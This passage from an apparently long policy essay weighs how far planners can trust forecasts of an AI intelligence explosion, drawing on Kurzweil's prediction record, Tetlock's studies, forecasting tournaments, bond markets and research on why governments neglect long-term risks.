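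Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, organised an independent check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers graded 172 statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers came to him directly, and a second group through Youtopia, a volunteering website. He later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the totals.

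| Graded by | Predictions | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were partly right or impossible to decide. Dan Luu, who compared the records of several well-known futurists, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate.

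Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads each prediction. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counts the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, reasoning that cameras and music players are portable computers. He treats a technology that was still a few years away in 2009 as "essentially correct" because the book gave dates by decade.

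The totals also depend on how the grader divides the text. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that Kurzweil may treat a chain of linked statements as a single failure, while the volunteers graded each link. Suppose a forecaster makes ten separate predictions that come true and four linked ones that all fail. The score is 10 out of 14, or 71%, if each statement counts separately, and 10 out of 11, or 91%, if the chain counts once. Kurzweil's own count of his predictions for 2009 rose from 108 to 147.

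None of these percentages measures skill, because none accounts for how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil wrongly predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel. He was right that local roads would still be mostly conventional, but that took little insight. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is well above chance for predictions this specific, though he concedes that nobody can work out a proper chance rate for them. Luu gave a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, but Caplan mostly makes very conservative bets against other people's bad predictions, so a planner would learn little from his record about when to expect a superintelligence.

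The pattern of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than the total. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that it had really risen by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide increase came from fewer early deaths rather than from old people living longer. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Luu uses the term "rounding up" for Kurzweil's habit of picking the most favourable figure and assuming that it will accelerate. Armstrong's 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality, and graded them all false. Another reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation.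 That is a point in his favour, since an intelligence explosion would probably begin with software.

If a forecaster's predictions always came true late by the same amount, planners could still use them by correcting the dates. Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. That could mean either that his predictions are ten years too early or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. He made the 2045 forecast in 2005, so the first correction would move the Singularity to 2055 and the second to 2085. The results for 2009 cannot show which correction to use, and Armstrong's volunteers did not regrade those predictions in 2019.

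### Do forecasters predict what they hope to live to see?

Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. Critics have long suspected that people who predict a singularity choose a date they might live to see. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that each forecaster expected it around their own seventieth birthday. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

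Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law for human-level AI. Of 95 dated predictions made since 1950, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tested whether young forecasters predicted a much longer wait for AI than old ones, as the law implies. If they did, age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

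The law might still hold for forecasts of mind uploading, which could save a forecaster from dying in a way that human-level AI might not. But this evidence does not give planners grounds to dismiss early dates for AI as wishful thinking.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. A date that near makes the work seem relevant, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the very long-range predictions had not yet come due. The similarity between expert and non-expert answers is harder to explain away, and it suggests that knowledge of AI contributed little to the predictions.

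Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that practice at predicting the first human-level AI. They also distinguish "grind", a large amount of known work, from "insight". Managers can estimate how long grind will take, and even video games, which need plenty of creativity, usually come out near the announced date. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because a proof depends on insight. A forecast that extends a trend in computing power therefore needs a separate argument that no new insight is required.

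### How far ahead anyone can see

Long-range forecasts on other subjects might show how much confidence to place in a predicted date decades away. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for such evidence and found little that was usable. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which a chess computer might or might not satisfy. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and their sponsors seldom planned to check the results, so forecasters were not rewarded for accuracy. A correct forecast may also have been an easy one, which is hard to judge without comparing it to a simple method such as extending the trend. In 1980, for example, forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 4% too high, but most of the people alive in 2000 had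 already been born.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study that avoids most of these faults. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected thousands of clearly gradable forecasts from specialists, mostly for one to five years ahead. The specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields, or to beat a simple extension of past rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. Accuracy fell for more distant dates. The book had almost no data beyond five years, so it doesn't show that forecasting is worthless after that point, as readers often conclude.

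Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the movement of national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where expertise had not helped at short range. This gives planners some reason to trust experts' longer-range forecasts in fields where their short-term record is good.

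The results also depend on near misses. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues regraded the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared when they regraded them as if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples and forecasters who had little time to think.

The study also tested whether forecasters understand how risk builds up. If an event has a constant probability f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

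P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war adds up to 63% over a century, but people tend to underestimate the total. If the annual chance of an intelligence explosion were 3%, a number invented for illustration, the total would be about 11% over a four-year term of office and 53% over 25 years. A politician could reasonably think the event unlikely during her term, while a pension fund planning over 25 years treats it as more likely than not. This calculation assumes a constant annual probability, however, and for AI the probability presumably rises as the systems improve.

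Nobody has tested whether experts can forecast fast-changing technology 25 years ahead. Tetlock classed variables as slow if they had changed in at least 5% but less than 25% of cases over 25 years, so his forecasters could draw a base rate from past cases. Forecasters of a singularity have no base rate because there are no past cases. In 1997, Tetlock's forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year period ends in 2097.

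### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about particular AI benchmarks are easier to grade, and several can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They made individual forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them.

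In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. But the forecasters were not biased against technology in general, since both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, including the cost of hydrogen made with clean electricity.

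In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Accuracy on the short-term questions does little to settle this disagreement, because the people who did better on them were not systematically on one side.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, which also tends to underestimate AI progress. The panel forecast METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026, and AI had nearly reached the median forecast by May.

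Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI automates its own research, made numerical predictions for 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded them in early 2026 and found that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group was grading its own work, as Kurzweil had, but the result counted against it. At that pace, three years of predicted progress from January 2025 would take about four years and seven months, moving the end of 2027 to the summer of 2029. An error of that size matters much more for a company's hiring plan than for a treaty.

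Surveys of researchers have been less stable. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and got 2060. Its survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave 2047, thirteen years sooner. Respondents who were asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a combined forecast of 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, but the answers are 69 years apart, so the wording affected the forecast much more than anything the researchers learned between surveys.

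Researchers in the 2016 survey also forecast smaller achievements, some of which came earlier than expected and others later. They expected an AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years. Six years later, in 2022, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a speed record for a folding robot of only 30 to 40 garments an hour.

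On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median dates for general AI moved later even while AI systems passed individual benchmarks early. These trends are compatible because the site's main question requires a single system that can pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. The date depends on whichever ability arrives last, so rapid progress in mathematics or programming hardly changes it. An intelligence explosion would not require the ability to assemble a model car, so it could begin before the Metaculus date. Officials who use that date as a deadline for preparing could therefore be too late, even if the forecast is accurate.

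Forecasting errors are too irregular for planners to correct by moving every date earlier or later. Planners can still use forecasts to set a range of dates, and methods that don't depend on a single forecast need little more than that. When competent forecasters disagree by decades, a legislature has good reason not to adopt a blueprint plan, but the disagreement doesn't justify assuming the latest date.

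### What budget offices assume

Some public institutions already look decades ahead. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, publish 75-year projections. Their 2025 report assumes that output per hour of work will eventually grow by 1.63% a year, with a low-growth case of 1.33% and a high-growth case of 1.93%. All three rates are far below what an intelligence explosion would imply. After 75 years, an hour of work would produce about 3.4 times as much as today in the central case, 2.7 times as much in the low case and 4.2 times as much in the high case.

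The US Congressional Budget Office makes projections 30 years ahead. In March 2025 it projected that total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, would grow by about 1.1% a year. It usually tests its projections with growth half a percentage point higher and lower. Its separate December 2024 report on AI described how the technology might affect growth, jobs, tax revenue and spending, but included no scenario of explosive growth.

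Kurzweil objected to this kind of projection in the 2001 essay that set out his law. He complained that Social Security's forecasters assumed a fixed growth rate of 3.5% for the next fifty years, and called this the most ludicrous result of linear thinking. He expected longer lives to raise the cost of pensions, but thought faster growth would more than pay for it. He also wrote that recessions would probably be shallow and short, and that the underlying growth rate would double about every ten years.

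The fixed assumption has done better so far. If growth had started at 3.5% in 2001 and doubled each decade, it would have reached 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021. The US economy has grown by about 2% a year on average since 2001, and in 2008 it entered its deepest recession since the 1930s. (The trustees were also less optimistic than Kurzweil said. Their central assumption at the time was that productivity would grow by around 1.5% a year.) A treasury that budgeted on Kurzweil's curve would have overestimated its revenue, though twenty-five years of steady growth do not prove that growth will stay steady.

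Low growth is usually a cautious assumption for a pension system, because unexpected growth brings in more money. In an intelligence explosion, however, revenue might fall while the economy grows. Social Security gets most of its income from a tax on wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the economy's output while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 25%. Total wages then fall from 60 to 50 for every 100 units of original output, and revenue from the wage tax falls by a sixth. Congress would not learn of this risk from the trustees' high-growth case, which only makes ordinary growth a little faster.

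In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted US output per person under several possible futures, including a singularity. A benign singularity sends the line almost straight up, while human extinction caused by hostile machines drops it to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either case much weight. They preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, leaving people about 3% richer than they would otherwise have been. The bank did not work out what it would do in either extreme case.

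### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more accurate than survey answers. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They argued that these rates should rise if investors expect such a change, whether they think the result will be good or bad. The EMH in the title is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that market prices reflect the available information.

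People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow and spend. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders become scarce, so borrowers have to offer more. Economists write the standard version as

i = ρ + γg + x

Here i is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the annual chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and x is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expects growth of 30% instead, the interest rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but everyone expects a 10% chance of extinction each year, the interest rate is about 13%.

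Long-term rates were far below such levels in January 2023, when 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. They also compared countries and periods and found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

The test detects certainty well but moderate risk poorly. Suppose there is a probability p that growth jumps from 2% to 30% ten years from now and stays there. If it does, people will be hundreds of times richer in thirty years, and a bond that pays out then is worth very little to them. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the case in which growth stays at 2%. With the same values of ρ and γ, the 30-year rate would be as follows.

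| Probability of explosive growth after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

Unless p is close to 1, the increase in the 30-year rate is roughly −ln(1 − p)/30. The same formula applies if p is the probability of extinction within the thirty years, because bondholders would not be alive to be repaid. In the earlier example, preparing was worthwhile for the government once the chance of a fast future passed about 8%, which would raise the 30-year rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Even if all bond investors believed that the government ought to prepare, an official would probably not notice this from bond prices.

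Real rates have risen since the test appeared. By the end of 2025 the same kind of bond paid about 2.5%. Taken literally, the formula converts a one-percentage-point increase into a 26% chance of explosive growth or extinction. But heavy government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's smaller bond holdings could also explain the rise, and nobody can separate these causes by looking at the rate alone.

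In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI on US bond yields by looking at how yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors think explosive growth or extinction was more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have lowered their growth estimates or become less worried about extreme outcomes. The study covers only a few releases, and other news in the same weeks could also have moved yields.

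Critics of the test doubt that people who expect a singularity can move the price. An investor who is sure that long-term rates will rise sharply can bet against bonds, but may lose money for years before they do, and clients may leave before then. Someone who expects extinction can gain only by borrowing and spending beforehand, and banks limit how much they will lend. Investors can also react slowly to a publicly known danger. US share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan.

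The link between growth and saving may also fail. The equation treats the population as one person who shares in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, even if they think the economy will boom, and their extra saving would push interest rates down. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up, whether or not their investments pay off. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors do not confidently expect a singularity soon, but they do not show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

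### Why accepting Kurzweil's view might not triple share prices

Kurzweil's 2001 essay opens by promising readers $40 trillion for understanding it. He reasoned that share prices reflect expected growth and that investors expect growth to be linear. He calculated that prices would triple if investors adopted his exponential view. The world's shares were then worth about $20 trillion, so shareholders would gain $40 trillion. He thought investors would come to accept his view over the next several years.

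A standard formula shows what the claim leaves out. If a company's dividends D grow at rate g for ever, and investors require a return of i, its shares are worth

D / (i − g)

Prices triple if the gap between i and g shrinks to a third, for instance from 3% to 1%. In Kurzweil's argument, g rises and i stays the same, but if the interest-rate argument is right, i rises too. That argument gives i = ρ + γg when there is no risk of extinction, so the gap is ρ + (γ − 1)g. When γ is 1, the gap is ρ, and faster growth does not change share prices. When γ is 2 and ρ is 1%, raising growth from 2% to 4% widens the gap from 3% to 5%, and prices fall by 40%. Investors could therefore accept all of Kurzweil's claims about growth and still have no reason to pay more for shares in general.

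The rise he expected did not come in the next several years. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, stood at about 1,300 when he published the essay, fell below 800 in October 2002, and did not close above 4,000 until April 2021. Even a tripling would not have clearly shown that investors expected faster economic growth, since prices also rise when investors expect companies to keep a larger share of what the economy produces. Similarly, investors may pay a high price for shares in AI companies today because they expect those companies to take business from other firms, even if they don't expect the economy as a whole to grow faster.

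## Why governments plan for the near term, and attempts to change that

A finance minister with an accurate forecast of an intelligence explosion would still have to persuade colleagues to spend money preparing for it, and might leave office before anyone could tell whether the money had prevented any harm.

Short-termism is the tendency of decision-makers to give too little weight to costs and benefits that fall beyond their time in office. "Too little" is hard to judge because a government may have good reasons to neglect a distant problem. In *Governing for the Future*, Boston (2014) suggests judging governments by whether they prevent foreseeable, serious and avoidable harms when they can easily afford the remedy. He admits that people will disagree about each of these terms. The exhaustion of a pension fund on a known date meets the criteria fairly easily. A minister who ignores the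 singularity because she does not believe in it may be making a forecasting mistake, which a longer term of office would not correct.

### Where short-termism comes from

Elections are often blamed for governments' short-term planning. Nordhaus (1975) modelled a government that stimulates the economy before each election and leaves the inflation for afterwards. The evidence for such cycles is mixed. In *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2005) found that deficits grew in election years, but that the effect came from countries holding their first few elections after becoming democracies. Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled the earlier studies and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets before elections, but less than researchers have claimed. Elections therefore seem to explain only part of the problem in established democracies,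 at least for total spending.

Voters' limited attention is a separate cause. In a talk called *Representing future generations*, the philosopher Tyler John points out that predicting what a policy will do in twenty years takes a lot of effort. So voters judge what has happened recently instead, and politicians respond with benefits visible before the next election.

Voters may also care about the future but doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, trace this doubt to two problems: officials may serve their own ends instead of the public's, and a government may later find that a promise no longer suits it. Suppose the winner of each presidential election has a 10% chance of cancelling a programme. A benefit due in forty years has to survive ten elections, so its chance of arriving is 0.9¹⁰, or about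 35%. A perfectly patient voter would value the benefit at about a third of its promised size, as would an impatient voter who trusted the government completely but discounted the future at 2.7% a year.

Organised interests matter because the people who pay for a long-term policy usually know that they are paying. A limit on the size of AI training runs would cost a few companies a great deal of money in a particular year. The benefit would be spread across everyone, and if the limit worked, nobody would see the accident it prevented. John adds that politicians often depend on groups with short-term interests for campaign funding.

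Finally, future people cannot vote, lobby or sue. Boston quotes Yoshihiko Noda, then prime minister of Japan, telling the United Nations in 2012 that parliamentary democracy offers no guarantee that anyone will properly represent future people. Self-interest makes this worse, because voters will never meet anyone born after they die.

Addressing one of these causes may do nothing about the others. Longer terms of office would give politicians more time to get credit for a good policy, but voters who expected the next government to cancel it would still object to paying for it.

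### Disaster spending and votes

The best-known evidence on voters comes from natural disasters, where researchers can compare spending before and after the damage. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for American counties between 1988 and 2004. It compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings, so that a county's usual politics does not distort the result.

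Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

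Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighting programme meant mostly to address terrorism.

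Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage in the next election cycle. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two cycles reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage was about 70 times the spending, so each dollar prevented about 0.105 times 70, or a little over $7. They then added the savings from later cycles, each about a third smaller than the one before because of interest and wear, for a total of about $15. Their standard error implies that the $7 could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $7 is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less if the government had already chosen the best ones.

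Despite its title, the study only weakly supports the idea that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so a long wait for completion cannot be the whole explanation. They also responded about equally to relief in the election year and relief over three years. Healy and Malhotra treat this as evidence against short-sightedness, although it measures how long voters remember more than how far ahead they look. The clearest difference was that payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, while relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not.

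This result is discouraging for anyone who wants voters to reward standing capacity for AI. Inspectors and emergency powers would protect everyone but give no one a direct payment, so they might earn no votes even if they took effect immediately.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results show what voters reward but may be weak evidence of what they want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents still preferred prevention after reading ten reasons to favour relief. They also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention.

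People can voice support in a survey without having to act on it, and these samples were not random, although Gilens and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers. They therefore checked real votes, and found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. Another limitation is that their survey questions were about disasters in general, and they note that support for particular measures can vary dramatically even for the same threat.

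The two studies can both be right if voters want prevention but never find out who paid for it. Television crews film helicopters after a flood but seldom film a new drain. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in the journal *Political Behavior* which found that people opposed spending on disaster preparedness because they lacked information about its advantages, rather than because they lacked first-hand experience of disasters. If so, a politician could benefit from publicising preparation. However, nobody can yet offer voters an estimate for AI like Healy and Malhotra's $7.

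### Impatience and distrust

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to find out why people care less about benefits that arrive later. In the experiment in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), 1,067 Americans read a short briefing on Social Security. It said that the pension system would run into financial trouble, costing people $300 a year in higher taxes and $300 a year in lower benefits, but that a smaller tax increase and benefit cut now would prevent this. Some respondents read that the trouble would start in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

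Support was 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. This effect was moderate, about the same size as the difference in support between people with and without a college degree. Most respondents opposed the reform in any case.

The respondents did not judge the benefit by its rate of return, as an investor would. Because the benefit was the same size in each version, its return fell from about 15% a year at the shortest delay to about 2% at the longest. Jacobs and Matthews also wrote versions in which later benefits were larger, to keep the return constant, but the effect of delay was not detectably different.

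To separate impatience from doubt, the researchers told some respondents that experts agreed the plan would work. This barely changed their confidence in it, so the test couldn't separate the two. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefit moved from 5 to 40 years away. Among people who trusted the government more, delay had no detectable effect. The published article, *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), likewise concludes that the bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty about the long term.

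This result is tentative. A standard three-question scale of political trust showed no such pattern. The pattern was clear only when trust was measured with the question about waste and respondents said whether they were willing to pay, and it was strongest among those who had read nothing about the plan's chances. Jacobs and Matthews report and explain each of these steps, but a pattern found after so much narrowing needs to be replicated. People who distrust the government may also differ from others in ways the controls missed.

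Their later experiments are better evidence because they directly varied the reason for trust. In *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, Jacobs and Matthews (2015) asked Americans about a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when respondents read that local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, rather than Congress, would manage the money. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. Rules that kept the tax in a separate fund for its stated purpose also helped, but handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little. Making an AI regulator independent might therefore not make voters more willing to pay for it, even if there are other good reasons to do so.

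Other experiments find that people want benefits sooner but care more about how large they are. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives. The policies differed in cost, purpose, delay, and number of lives saved, which ranged from 500 to 100,000. The oldest respondents were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 50 years than one that paid off within 10. But people generally preferred saving many lives later to saving a few sooner. Barnfield expected support to drop sharply for benefits that would arrive after the respondent's own death, but found little sign of this, so selfishness is an unlikely explanation for the preference for earlier benefits.

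Barnfield also cites experiments in Japan and Finland that found a preference for earlier benefits. In Finland the preference was slight and political trust did not change it, which is another reason to be cautious about the American result.

People may be most comfortable with sacrifices that begin a little later. *A tragedy of the horizons* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults, who were shown twelve versions of a carbon tax. Support was highest for taxes that would start a few years ahead, and respondents preferred the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 to that of halving emissions by 2030. Individual impatience, measured separately, accounted for much of this. A trigger plan for AI has a similar attraction, because a legislature can adopt it today and it requires no sacrifice until a system crosses the threshold. The same impatience would give the legislature a reason to weaken the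 plan when the sacrifice was due to begin.

Measurement is a problem for all such work. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions mix attitudes to risk with attitudes to time. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 next year may be impatient, or may doubt that the researcher will pay. The paper proposes an affordable version of a laboratory method in which people divide a budget between earlier and later payments.

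These experiments have a more basic limitation when applied to a singularity: they told participants what the future outcomes would be, whereas voters considering an intelligence explosion would first have to decide whether to believe in it. The briefing on Social Security stated the future loss as a fact, and Barnfield's policies came with the number of lives they would save. The researchers did this to vary only the delay.

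### When governments do invest

The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States for *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). As Boston summarises it, Jacobs found that governments are most likely to accept costs now for benefits later when three conditions hold. The first is that the government is unlikely to lose the next election over the decision. The second is that political leaders broadly agree that the policy will work and that a later government will not raid or misuse it. The third is that institutions give well-organised groups that would bear the cost enough reason to accept it, for example because they cannot easily pass it to others.

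Canada's pension reform of 1997 is one of his cases. In 1995 the chief actuary projected that the Canada Pension Plan's reserve would run out in about twenty years, and that contributions would eventually have to reach around 14% of covered earnings. The federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from about 6% to 9.9% by 2003 and to build up a much larger fund. The governing Liberals faced an opposition split among four parties. Leaders trusted the actuary's figures, and an investment board at arm's length from ministers made the money harder to divert to other uses. Employers and workers could see that rejecting the increase would lead to higher contributions later.

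Other pension reforms delayed the losses they imposed. In 1983 the US Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but the increase did not begin for about twenty years. Congress passed the reform when the pension fund was months from running short. A reform with effects over several decades can therefore depend on an immediate crisis.

Independent central banks are a more permanent remedy for short-termism. A government tempted to cut interest rates before an election can hand the decision to unelected officials. Britain's new Labour government did this in May 1997, five days after winning the election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. But countries whose citizens already disliked inflation may have been more willing to create independent banks,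 so independence may not explain all of the difference in inflation.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can cooperate against a slow danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and aerosols, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed thirteen years later to cut production, and afterwards to end it. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. DuPont, the largest American producer, had come to support international limits, which would create a market for substitutes.

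Defence ministries also look far ahead. The US Navy has to give Congress a thirty-year shipbuilding plan, and expects its newest aircraft carriers to serve for about fifty years. Planners can count on officers, contractors and towns with shipyards to defend the spending. But congressional analysts have regularly found that the shipbuilding plans would cost more than the Navy has usually received, which makes them less reliable.

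| Case | Evidence of the problem | Organised support | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pensions | a projected date of exhaustion | provinces, future pensioners | higher contributions |
| Central banks | the inflation rate | savers, lenders | control of interest rates |
| Montreal Protocol | measured damage to ozone | campaigners, makers of substitutes | other chemicals |
| Defence | rivals' forces | armed forces, contractors, shipyard towns | familiar weapons and training |
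| Singularity | partial measures of AI's speed | some researchers and company leaders | none agreed |

The situation in the bottom row could improve. METR's measurements at Anthropic are a start on the first column, and some AI companies have supported a joint slowdown. The last column is the hardest to improve, because a chemical company could replace one refrigerant with another and still sell refrigeration, but an AI company that gives up a more capable model gives up its product. There may be partial substitutes, such as narrower systems that are useful and less dangerous.

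The Montreal Protocol also suggests that governments can act without certainty. They signed it before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty included regular reviews, and its members tightened it as the evidence improved. That approach suits a problem whose severity is in doubt, as long as the evidence arrives gradually.

### Institutions for future generations

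Several countries have created bodies meant to make their governments plan further ahead. The five best-known have very different powers.

| Body | Started | Main powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | members of parliament respond to a government report on the future once a term | permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 | could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | vacant from 2006, later abolished |
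| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008 | could investigate complaints and ask authorities to stop environmental damage | merged into the general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 2016 | reviews public bodies, which must answer its recommendations publicly | still operating |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009 | advises ministries and trains officials | still operating |

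Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament and, according to John, serves as a think tank on long-term matters. It normally has no bills to amend, so members from rival parties can discuss awkward subjects without a vote at stake, but ministers can also ignore their conclusions. The committee took an early interest in AI, and in 2021 it questioned the language model GPT-3 at a hearing. The hearing was an experiment in using AI rather than a plan for governing it.

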